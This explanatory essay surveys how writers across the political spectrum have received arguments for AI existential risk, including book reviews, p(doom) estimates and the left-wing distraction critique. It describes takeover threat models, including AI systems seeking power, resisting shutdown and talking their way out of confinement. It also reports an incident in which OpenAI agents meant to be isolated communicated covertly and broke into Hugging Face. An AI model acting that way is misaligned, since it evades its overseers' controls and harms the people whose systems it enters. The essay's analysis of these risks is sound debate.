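# How public intellectuals across politics have received AI existential risk, and how group loyalty shapes the debate

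## The claim of extinction risk and the groups that argue about it

AI existential risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's control over its future. For years only a small circle of philosophers and programmers discussed it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Nobel laureates, company heads, politicians and newspaper columnists joined the discussion, and they have not divided along familiar political lines. Most of the dispute concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built such a system yet, so the case for the risk rests largely on an argument about what would happen if somebody did.

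### The argument in four steps

Philosophers have written out the argument at various lengths. Joe Carlsmith's much-cited version has six premises. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026) uses two: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Four steps are enough to show where people reject the argument.

1. Capability: AI may come to exceed human ability.
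2. Goals: its goals may differ from ours.
3. Power: most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and to resist shutdown.
4. Control: humans may then be unable to correct it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded by the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, has pressed the case harder than almost anyone. MIRI's *The Problem* points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game of Go to beating any human in three days. An AI that could do AI research might also speed up its own improvement. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the underlying view of intelligence. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott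 Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that some later model will surpass humans in the same sense. Other critics, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, doubt that larger language models will ever learn to plan. But the argument may not require superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues observe that millions of human-level AIs running much of the economy and the weapons could be dangerous enough.

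The argument's step about goals starts from the fact that developers do not write goals into a modern AI. They train a neural network until it behaves well, and cannot read off what it has learned to pursue. Researchers once trained an agent to open chests with keys, and in places with plenty of keys it collected keys and ignored the chests. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad describes telling GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asking whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weaker evidence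 than it looks, because MIRI claims that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values. Thorstad argues more convincingly that misalignment can be minor, as it would be in a system that slightly overvalued green tea, and that the known laboratory failures mostly come from very simple systems.

The power step is called instrumental convergence. A system with almost any goal does better if it keeps running, keeps its goal and has more resources. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares compare this to drivers bound for different towns, nearly all of whom stop for fuel, in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Pinker objects that such scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* (2026). His objection misses the advocates' version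 of the argument, which requires only that the system be indifferent to people.

Thorstad's objection is harder to answer because he grants that power is useful. He separates three claims that advocates tend to treat as one: that power would help agents reach a wide range of goals, that agents are therefore likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses its own. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. The step about power therefore depends on the step about goals, since it holds only if the system's goals include little or nothing that would restrain it.

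In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found ways to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?* (2026), sees the break-in as a small-scale example of what the advocates describe, AI pursuing a task single-mindedly but without malice. The break-in supports the second of Thorstad's claims far better than the third.

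Critics of the control step expect warning and time to respond. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that the dangers will not be sudden and that people will be able to change course. The security technologist Bruce Schneier reports this view with some sympathy in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on something fallible, whether a switch or a human overseer, and that small risks accumulate. The arithmetic supports them, but only over the few thousand years they have in mind. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year comes to about 63% over a thousand years and about 2% over twenty.

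Some critics do not dispute any of the four steps. Those who make the distraction argument say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, which could be true even if the argument for extinction risk were sound. Others weigh the risk against the dangers AI might prevent. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis that breaks speakers' views into chains of reasons, records five speakers who argue that superintelligent AI would help humanity survive nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change, and is therefore more likely to save humanity than to end it. A few critics would accept human extinction because wiser successors might replace us.

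### What p(doom) measures

People in this debate often compress their view of all the steps into a single number, p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues show how one might build the number up. They picture four layers of protection: science stalls, humanity bans the research, the AI's goals leave people unharmed, or overseers reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is lost only if all four fail, so

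P(doom) = P(science does not stall) × P(no ban) × P(hostile goals) × P(oversight fails),

where each factor assumes that the layers before it have already failed. Somebody who gives every layer an even chance of holding gets 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. With a 10% chance per layer the answer is about 66%, and with 90% it is one in ten thousand. Fairly ordinary differences of judgement about each layer therefore multiply into enormous differences at the end, and none of the inputs comes from measurement.

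People who give the same probability of extinction can still disagree about the risk, because their estimates may cover different periods. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, had earlier put it at 10% over twenty years. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's figure would mean at least 1% a year and Hinton's about half that. Hinton has also put "the existential threat" above 50%, without giving a date. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90%, but only if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

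Writers disagree about the outcome as much as the date. Swoboda and colleagues would reserve the word "existential" for extinction. Cappelen and colleagues also count a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AIs hold political power and humans keep much of their private freedom. That world would count under the definition at the start of this section if the loss of control were irreversible. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses four broad approaches to defining the term and treats extinction as only one of them. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of the 21 Effective Altruism Forum readers who answered did not regard disempowerment as doom. That sample is too small to represent any wider group, though the respondents were presumably people who use the term.

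People who estimate the risk may also have different routes to catastrophe in mind. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with a slow accumulation of damage to economies and political institutions, until some shock brings an irreversible collapse. Someone who considers only a takeover and someone who also counts the slow route, or deliberate misuse by terrorists, can both answer "20%" and agree about very little. Isaac King, whose criticisms appear in *What is "p(doom)"?*, adds that professing a high number marks the speaker as a member of a particular social group. If he is right, the figure reflects loyalty as well as belief, and a listener cannot easily tell how much of each.

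### The groups

Michel Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes most of the camps that follow. He discloses that his employer receives money from one of the main funders of AI safety work, and he describes that side more kindly than its opponents would.

The rationalist community is a network of people around the website LessWrong and related blogs who study how to reason well and who took up AI risk early. Yudkowsky is its central figure. In the late 1990s he wanted superintelligence built as fast as possible, but he turned against building it after failing to find a method he thought would make it benevolent.

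Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It began in Oxford philosophy circles with a focus on extreme poverty. A growing concern for future people then led many members to AI. The movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has put more than $530 million into reducing AI risk since 2016.

Both contribute to the AI safety community, which consists of researchers, funders and writers who organise to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Since 2023 it has also included eminent scientists such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Its members disagree, sometimes bitterly, about whether a safety-minded company such as Anthropic reduces the danger or adds to it.

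The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates who work on present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse. It took shape in the mid-2010s, when studies found racial bias in facial recognition and in tools for criminal sentencing. Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed in 2020, is one of its best-known members. According to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the community differs from the safety side mainly in considering the probability of uncontrollable AI negligible for the foreseeable future.

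Accelerationists hold that developers should build AI as fast as possible and that restraint is the greater danger. The label "effective accelerationism" spread on Twitter from late 2022, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen popularised a milder version of the view. Fewer people use the label now, but Justen finds the same outlook among the technology investors around Donald Trump's White House.

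The normal technology view is more a position than a group. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton set it out in April 2025, arguing that AI will spread without a sudden break and that people will manage it, much as happened with electricity or the internet.

### Why one line cannot hold them

These people's positions on AI do not follow the left-right divide. Andreessen and Steve Bannon are both on the American right, but in 2025 Bannon, like the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, fought the technology investors' attempt to stop states from regulating AI. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* noted in 2023 that some people on both the left and the right take uncontrollable AI seriously, while others on both sides do not.

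The trouble comes from treating three questions as one: how capable AI will become, how dangerous it is, and who should control it. Three groups typically answer roughly as follows, with "dangerous" referring to extinction risk.

| Group | Will AI soon exceed human ability? | Is extinction a serious danger? | Who should control AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety community | Yes | Yes | Public authorities should restrain companies |
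| Accelerationists | Yes | No | Private builders, with little regulation |
| AI ethics community | No | No | Public authorities should restrain companies |

Each pair of groups agrees on exactly one of the three questions. Safety advocates and accelerationists both expect AI to become extremely capable. Accelerationists and ethics researchers both dismiss extinction, though for nearly opposite reasons. Safety advocates and ethics researchers both distrust companies that operate without outside oversight. A single spectrum can't place each group closest to its allies, because those allies change with the question.

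The table simplifies a great deal. Some safety advocates work inside the companies that others want to restrain. In *2023* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball treated "actual, honest-to-goodness artificial intelligence" as a real possibility by 2023, but he subtitled the essay "Why I am Not a Doomer" ("doomer" is a label, often hostile, for people who think the risk is high). He accepts the claim about capability but not the one about danger. The question of control is also a national one. Schneier places those who see AI chiefly as a race with China or a matter of national security in a separate faction, and he regards the whole dispute as a contest over power and resources as much as a debate about technology.

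### Public intellectuals and turning points

A public intellectual, in this debate, is someone who argues about AI before a general audience and whose opinion influences people who cannot check the evidence themselves. Academic rank is not required, so the term covers Alexander, a psychiatrist with a blog, as well as Pinker. It covers Hinton when he speaks on television about human extinction, but not when he writes for fellow specialists. It also covers a company head who publishes an essay on where the technology should go. Politicians matter mostly as the people whom public intellectuals hope to persuade.

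The main dates are below. Those for September 2026 draw partly on events that Liron Shapira collected for his podcast in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* (2026).

- 2014: the philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- March 2023: an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asks AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months.
- May 2023: heads of AI companies and leading scientists sign a one-sentence statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
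- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face.
- Early September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning.
- Mid-September 2026: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a slower pace in "We Must Pace the Frontier".
- Late September 2026: Pinker declines Alexander's challenge to a public debate and answers him in an open letter.
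- Late September 2026: OpenAI withholds its newest model over safety concerns, and leading AI companies promise at the White House to police themselves.

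## Two books eleven years apart and how reviewers received them

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) presented much the same argument to two sets of reviewers. If politics determined how people respond to that argument, reviewers with similar politics should have reached similar verdicts. One difficulty with testing this, as an episode from 2000 shows, is that a reader who attacks the proposed remedy can easily look like someone who denies the danger.

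### Bill Joy's warning in 2000

In April 2000 Wired magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of atoms) could make humans extinct. All three can produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person could do damage with no obvious limit. He thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030.

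Joy described two ways robots could displace people without a sudden takeover. In the first, taken from the manifesto of the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, people hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. The second came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to outbid humans for energy and space, much as mammals from North America had wiped out most of South America's marsupials.

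Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which meant giving up research into the most dangerous technologies under an inspection regime like the one for biological weapons, but far larger. In *Joy, to the World*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Virginia Postrel concedes that the technologies "can be genuinely scary" but calls the remedy totalitarian, since inspectors would have to watch every garage and basement on a planet of six billion people. She sets the killer robots aside in a parenthesis, so her essay shows what a libertarian thought about banning research but says little about her view of AI. Brown and Duguid, who replied to Joy on different grounds, compared the mood to that of the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear generator in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse.

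Joy dated his unease to a hotel bar in 1998, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil told the philosopher John Searle that humans would become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Searle made nearly the same objection to Bostrom sixteen years later.

### What the two books claim

Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, argued that some route or other would probably lead to a mind far beyond the human level. He considered breeding cleverer people through embryo selection, connecting brains to computers, copying a brain into software, and programming an AI directly, and he thought the last two the most promising. He expected the final stretch to be fast, and gave a simple equation for it:

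dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is how hard it is to improve. While humans do the work, O grows slowly. Past a "crossover point", the AI does most of the work, so O rises with I. If R then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

Such a system would resist changes to its goals, so its makers would get one chance to choose them well. Bostrom discussed confining it to a "box" without access to the outside world, but expected it to persuade people to let it out. He preferred to give it the goal of doing what people would want after long thought. He also wanted research to advance slowly, through a worldwide collaboration to benefit all humanity.

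Yudkowsky and Soares skip most of this survey and write about the neural networks that companies now train. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Bostrom's problem was how to express a human value in terms a machine could use, while theirs is that developers no longer write the goals at all. They also go much further than Bostrom did by asking for an international ban that governments would be prepared to enforce.

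The books share the four steps of capability, goals, power and control, but differ in tone, certainty and remedy. By 2025, reviewers had also used ChatGPT. Any of these differences, as well as the reviewers' loyalties, could explain a change in the verdicts.

### Bostrom's reviewers

Several early reviewers were impressed. In *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Bailey (2014) recommended the book to readers of Reason, the magazine that had published Postrel's attack on Joy. He thought Bostrom too quick to dismiss merging brains with computers, and doubted that competing countries and companies would ever adopt his principle of developing AI only for the common good. Even so, he judged Bostrom "most likely right" that nobody could turn a superintelligence off or change its goals. The review did not necessarily mark a change in the magazine's position, because Bostrom mostly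 wanted researchers to be careful, which a libertarian can accept far more easily than Joy's proposal to forbid research.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reviewed Bostrom's book for the magazine Axess. *Superintelligence review* (Häggström, 2014) calls the book "terribly important". A Financial Times review, which Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute quoted, found "no doubting the force" of his arguments. It also called the problem worthy of the next generation's best mathematical talent, which is almost Bostrom's own phrase.

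Brundage's review in the academic journal Futures, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), was also favourable, but it included doubts about the speed of the takeoff. Brundage quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who regards "intelligence" as a name for having many good mental tools. On this view, there is no single place to improve intelligence and no obvious way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

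Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made the same point more forcefully. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, calls Bostrom's chapters on the routes to superintelligence the best survey he has seen, but rejects most of what follows. Bostrom's equation treats intelligence as one number that can rise almost without limit, and Davis thinks the prediction of a rapid takeoff depends heavily on that simplification. He argues that greater speed only saves time, since if machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can do whatever B can, given ten times as long. This argument is weaker when the machines are opponents, because A may not be able to wait. Davis also doubts that more intelligence always brings more power. Brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, with no spectacular result, and a superintelligence's greater intelligence might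 give it no more power over us than an elephant's gives it over a mouse.

Davis's most interesting objection concerns ethics. Bostrom imagines a machine that can manipulate anybody, yet considers it almost hopelessly hard to give that machine decent values. Davis replies that such a machine would have to understand what people consider moral, and he doesn't see the technical difficulty in then getting it to comply. He proposes choosing a group of admirable dead people and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead so that the AI cannot manipulate their opinions.

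Language models now discuss human morality fluently, as Davis expected, which settles half of this central disagreement. MIRI still disputes that understanding morality gives a system any reason to follow it. Davis was also more cautious than he first appears in his review. He did not object to restrictions that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence, which goes beyond anything Bostrom asked for, although he believed they would not affect actual research in the foreseeable future.

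In his October 2014 review in The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that computers, however powerful, have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*). He argued that we need to fear a malicious machine only if its malice is real, and that real malice requires consciousness. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, Forumite (2022) asked other effective altruists whether many of them were wasting their time if Searle was right.

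The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes Searle's reassurance that we need not fear computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us". This probably doesn't answer Bostrom's concern. In his best-known example, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips. It need not intend to destroy anybody, or experience anything at all. A chess program likewise beats people without wanting to win in Searle's sense.

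Other scientists complained that the book had little to do with their field. *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?*, by the British AI researcher Yorick Wilks, treats the book as a stimulating essay on economics and decision theory that rests on an "unsubstantiated hypothesis" closer to science fiction than to AI. Wilks (2019) returned to the subject in a lecture at Gresham College in London and named Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking among the book's admirers.

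In January 2015, the website Edge asked nearly two hundred scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Steven Pinker gave an early version of his objection that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried more about people giving clueless machines authority beyond their competence, a concern much closer to the Kaczynski passage that troubled Joy than to anything in Bostrom.

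### When the criticism turned to the believers

Maciej Cegłowski, a Polish-American programmer, gave the funniest and perhaps the most influential reply in *Superintelligence*, a talk in Zagreb (Cegłowski, 2016). He lays out six premises of Bostrom's case fairly, then attacks it from two directions. One is the "inside view", which examines the arguments. He argues that a huge advantage in intelligence does not guarantee control, since Stephen Hawking could not talk his cat into a carrier. Clever minds also need not be ambitious, as Cegłowski's brilliant roommate mostly played World of Warcraft. And chip designers stranded on a desert island would need centuries to make a microchip, because much of what we call intelligence belongs to a civilisation and not to one mind.

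Taking the "outside view", Cegłowski set the arguments aside and looked at who was making them. If strangers in robes came to your door with an irrefutable argument that a UFO was on its way, he said, you should still suspect a cult. He called belief in superintelligence a religion for atheists, with a god, a devil, immortality and an urgent need for money. He borrowed part of this approach from Scott Alexander, who had noticed that clever cranks could convince him of nearly anything and concluded that he should distrust his own sense of being convinced.

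The outside view is a sensible defence against cranks, but its verdict depends on who believes the argument. In 2016 Cegłowski could point to billionaires and bloggers. Since 2023, anyone using the same method has also had to count Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the believers. The method also doesn't show where the argument goes wrong, so it cannot reassure anyone who already finds the argument sound.

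Joy and Cegłowski both tell the story of the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. Joy is troubled that the physicists went ahead despite such dangers. Cegłowski argues that they could trust their calculation because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions, but that nobody understands minds nearly as well. He adds that fear of burning the atmosphere would have been a poor reason to forget that they were building nuclear weapons. By analogy, he meant that fear of an AI catastrophe should not distract people from surveillance and the power of technology companies, which is an early form of the distraction argument.

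Cegłowski thought the believers were frightened of themselves, like children in a tent who mistake their own shadows for a monster. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang developed this idea in "Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear", an essay for BuzzFeed News in December 2017. Musk had imagined an AI that, told to pick strawberries, covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang replied that corporations already pursue one goal and ignore every other consideration. He argued that the entrepreneurs had imagined a machine that behaved the way they did in business.

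Chiang's comparison works as satire, but it supports Bostrom more than it refutes him. If companies full of ordinary people can harm everyone by pursuing a narrow goal, and governments struggle to restrain them, then a single-minded machine looks more plausible.

The table gathers nine of these responses. They are a small set, picked by hand, and a few different choices would change the balance.

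| Writer | Outlet | Outlook | Verdict | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey | Reason, 2014 | Libertarian | Favourable | Nobody could switch it off or redirect it |
| Searle | New York Review of Books, 2014 | Philosopher in a liberal magazine | Against | Computers have no consciousness and so no motives |
| Davis | Own paper, 2014 | Computer scientist | Mostly against | Intelligence is not one quantity, and ethics is not the hard part |
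| Häggström | Axess, 2014 | Mathematician | Favourable | The subject deserves wide discussion |
| Unnamed reviewer | Financial Times, 2014 | Business newspaper | Favourable | The force of the arguments |
| Brundage | Futures, 2015 | Science policy researcher | Favourable | The risk deserves serious study |
| Cegłowski | Talk in Zagreb, 2016 | Critic of Silicon Valley | Against | Weak assumptions and a religious appeal |
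| Wilks | AI Magazine, 2017 | AI researcher | Against | No evidence that superintelligence is coming |
| Chiang | BuzzFeed News, 2017 | Critic of capitalism | Against | The fear describes companies, not machines |

### The reviewers of 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carried endorsements from the former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the actors Stephen Fry and Mark Ruffalo, the geneticist George Church, and Bruce Schneier. Publishers ask for such endorsements and print the favourable ones, so they are weak evidence of what anyone thinks. The retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan even says in his that he is sceptical that AI's present course will lead to extinction. The list does show that people of very different politics were willing to have their names on the book.

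Hardly any of the reviewers closest to the authors disputed that AI might kill everyone. *Book Review*, on the rationalist forum LessWrong, accepts the claim in the book's title once the word "probably" is added. Alexander, in *Book Review*, is more interested in the choice to be so blunt. Some people who worry about AI think a cautious message keeps academics, companies and governments listening. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing and might act if somebody made the case plainly. Alexander observes that each side believes its own message and also thinks it is better public relations.

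Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism, was harsher. In *More Was Possible*, she found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with premises they never fully explain. *Book Review*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argued that the book should be a wake-up call but called it "such a chore to read". These reviewers evidently wanted the book to succeed, which makes their complaints about its quality more believable.

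*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), published in Lawfare, which covers national security and law, treats the case as neither proven nor absurd. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in the liberal magazine The Argument, argues that the only thing that matters about the book is whether its claim is correct, which is the opposite of Cegłowski's outside view.

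Reviewers further from the authors attacked the claim itself. In The Atlantic, the science writer Adam Becker complained of a lack of evidence that superintelligence is coming. His headline called AI doomsayers "useful idiots", meaning people whose alarm serves the companies they oppose. In New Scientist, Jacob Aron found the argument superficially appealing but fatally flawed.

| Writer | Outlet | Outlook | Verdict | Main ground |
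|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Book Review* | LessWrong | Rationalist | Favourable | The argument holds, with "probably" added |
| Alexander | Astral Codex Ten | Rationalist | Sympathetic | The danger is real, and bluntness may work |
| Collier | Asterisk | Close to effective altruism | Critical | Incoherent, with unexplained premises |
| Transformer | Transformer | AI policy newsletter | Mixed | Right message, poor book |
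| Kraus | Lawfare | Security and law | Undecided | Three questions remain open |
| Becker | The Atlantic | Liberal magazine | Against | No evidence, and the alarm helps the companies |
| Aron | New Scientist | Popular science | Against | The argument is flawed |

### Whether politics predicted the verdict

Reviewers' politics had little to do with how they received Bostrom's book in its first year or so. A libertarian liked it, and a business newspaper published a favorable review. Searle criticized it in a left-liberal magazine, but his objection rested on a theory of consciousness that he had defended for decades and that has no obvious political content. Expertise didn't predict reviewers' opinions any better, since Davis and Wilks knew AI well and rejected the book, while Häggström, a mathematician, admired it.

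Politics is more visible with Cegłowski and Chiang. Both distrusted rich technologists and used that distrust as a reason to doubt what the technologists feared. Two writers cannot establish a trend, but in the first table their verdicts match their outlooks most clearly. Cegłowski also compared the promise to save all future people to the way communist officials excused present shortages by pointing to the happy future. A conservative could have made the same comparison, so even here the politics is not simply left-wing.

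The 2025 table includes no conservative, socialist or religious reviewers, so it cannot settle the question. Among the reviewers it does include, closeness to the AI safety community seems to matter more than politics. Reviewers in or near that community argued about how well the authors had made their case, while Becker and Aron, who are outside it, rejected the case itself.

The critics' arguments changed more clearly than their politics did. Searle's objection that computers have no autonomy or agency has almost disappeared. It was easier to make before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Critics can still deny that those agents were conscious, but that is no longer reassuring. Cegłowski's joke that AI risk is string theory for programmers, "completely inaccessible to experiment", has also dated, at least for existing systems. He had added "given our current technology",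 and researchers now have plenty of AI to experiment on.

Pinker still relies on the doubt about whether intelligence is a single quantity. In 2025 Becker repeated Wilks's 2017 complaint about missing evidence. The charge that worry about AI is a religion also survives almost word for word. In June 2026 Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* presented Cegłowski's talk again, including the cat and the string theory.

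In 2016 Cegłowski used the opacity of trained neural networks to argue against AI risk. He said an AI would find no obvious part of itself to adjust, so it could not easily make itself smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same opacity to argue that AI is dangerous, concluding that nobody can check what such a system wants before it is too powerful to correct.

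## The left: present harms, corporate power and extinction

Maciej Cegłowski and Ted Chiang doubted the warnings about superintelligence partly because they distrusted the people who gave them. Many left-wing writers have since taken the same view, and many also doubt that AI can do much. In early 2026 Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collected statements by writers in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1 that chatbots process patterns of words without thinking. The technology writer Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine".

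The idea owes a lot to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who with Timnit Gebru and two others coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models in 2021. Bender argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn what words mean, because nothing connects its words to the world. Better performance cannot refute this claim. Transformer complains that people who repeat Bender's claim mistake it for a forecast of what AI will be able to do. The complaint seems fair, since a program that doesn't understand words in Bender's sense may still be able to do harmful things, such as steal a password.

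Left-wing critics have three other objections, none of which depends on AI being weak. They say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that it advertises the companies' products, and that it descends from eugenics. People often conflate these objections, but each needs different evidence.

### The distraction argument

Attention, money and legislative time are limited, and the people AI already harms tend to have little of any of them. A 2023 editorial in Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors feared that doomsday talk would feed a race between nations and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to focus on known problems, such as misinformation,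 biased outputs and the loss of privacy.

The argument is strongest when the present harm is as grave as the predicted ones. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites a 2024 report by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that Israel's military had used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked those people so that the army could bomb them after they had entered their families' homes. Both systems worked as intended, and a public that worries mainly about losing control of AI may pay too little attention to the harm people do with AI they control.

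To confirm the argument, someone would have to show that present harms would get more attention, money or legislation if people talked less about extinction. It isn't enough to find that extinction gets a lot of coverage while bias goes unsolved, because one may not cause the other.

The best test so far looks at ordinary people's attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, balancing each sample for ideology and gender. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines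 in the style of the New York Times so that newspapers' differences in tone or politics would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows the effects of reading the existential-risk headlines. "Unclear" marks results that were not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

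| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12, unclear |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, unclear |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, unclear |

Only the fall of 0.42 in May looks like distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (adjusted p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger June study. In February, reading about extinction if anything made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm. In the June study, participants as a whole considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

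Hoes and Gilardi do not seem to have set out to defend people who fear extinction. Hoes used the phrase "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomes their result but calls the phrase obnoxious.

Participants in the experiments saw a handful of headlines once, and years of coverage might affect them differently. The researchers also muddled their measure of capability by asking how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" something. They noticed this after February and added separate questions.

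A more serious difficulty is that participants who read about extinction did not have to give up reading about anything else. When an editor prints a story about extinction, it may displace one about biased hiring software, and a comparison with people who read nothing cannot detect that loss. Participants can also rate every danger highly, while a legislative committee with limited time has to choose which one to take up.

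*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, is roughly right about what the experiments show. It treats them as evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether such talk diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

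Swoboda and colleagues look at institutions and find little sign that talk of extinction distracts them from present harms. California's governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Interest in AI ethics, judging by Google searches and continued funding for ethics organisations, had held steady or grown. One of the co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but anybody can check these examples. The examples show that legislators can attend to present harms while others talk about extinction, but not how many more bills on present harms would have passed otherwise.

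The same uncertainty applies to money. Coefficient Giving's spending on reducing AI risk would have paid for a great deal of research on discrimination. But if a funder from the effective altruism movement lost interest in superintelligence, it might well have bought malaria nets instead. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some choices do compete. For example, cleaning bias and abuse out of training data helps with present harms but may do nothing about extinction.

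### Extinction as advertising

An engineer who says his product could end the world is also saying that it is immensely powerful. Many left-wing critics think the second message is what matters, because investors and customers hear it too. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Alex Hanna describe artificial intelligence as a "bill of goods" that people sell to enrich themselves. Doctorow thinks technology companies move from one bubble to the next because they need to keep investors convinced that growth will continue.

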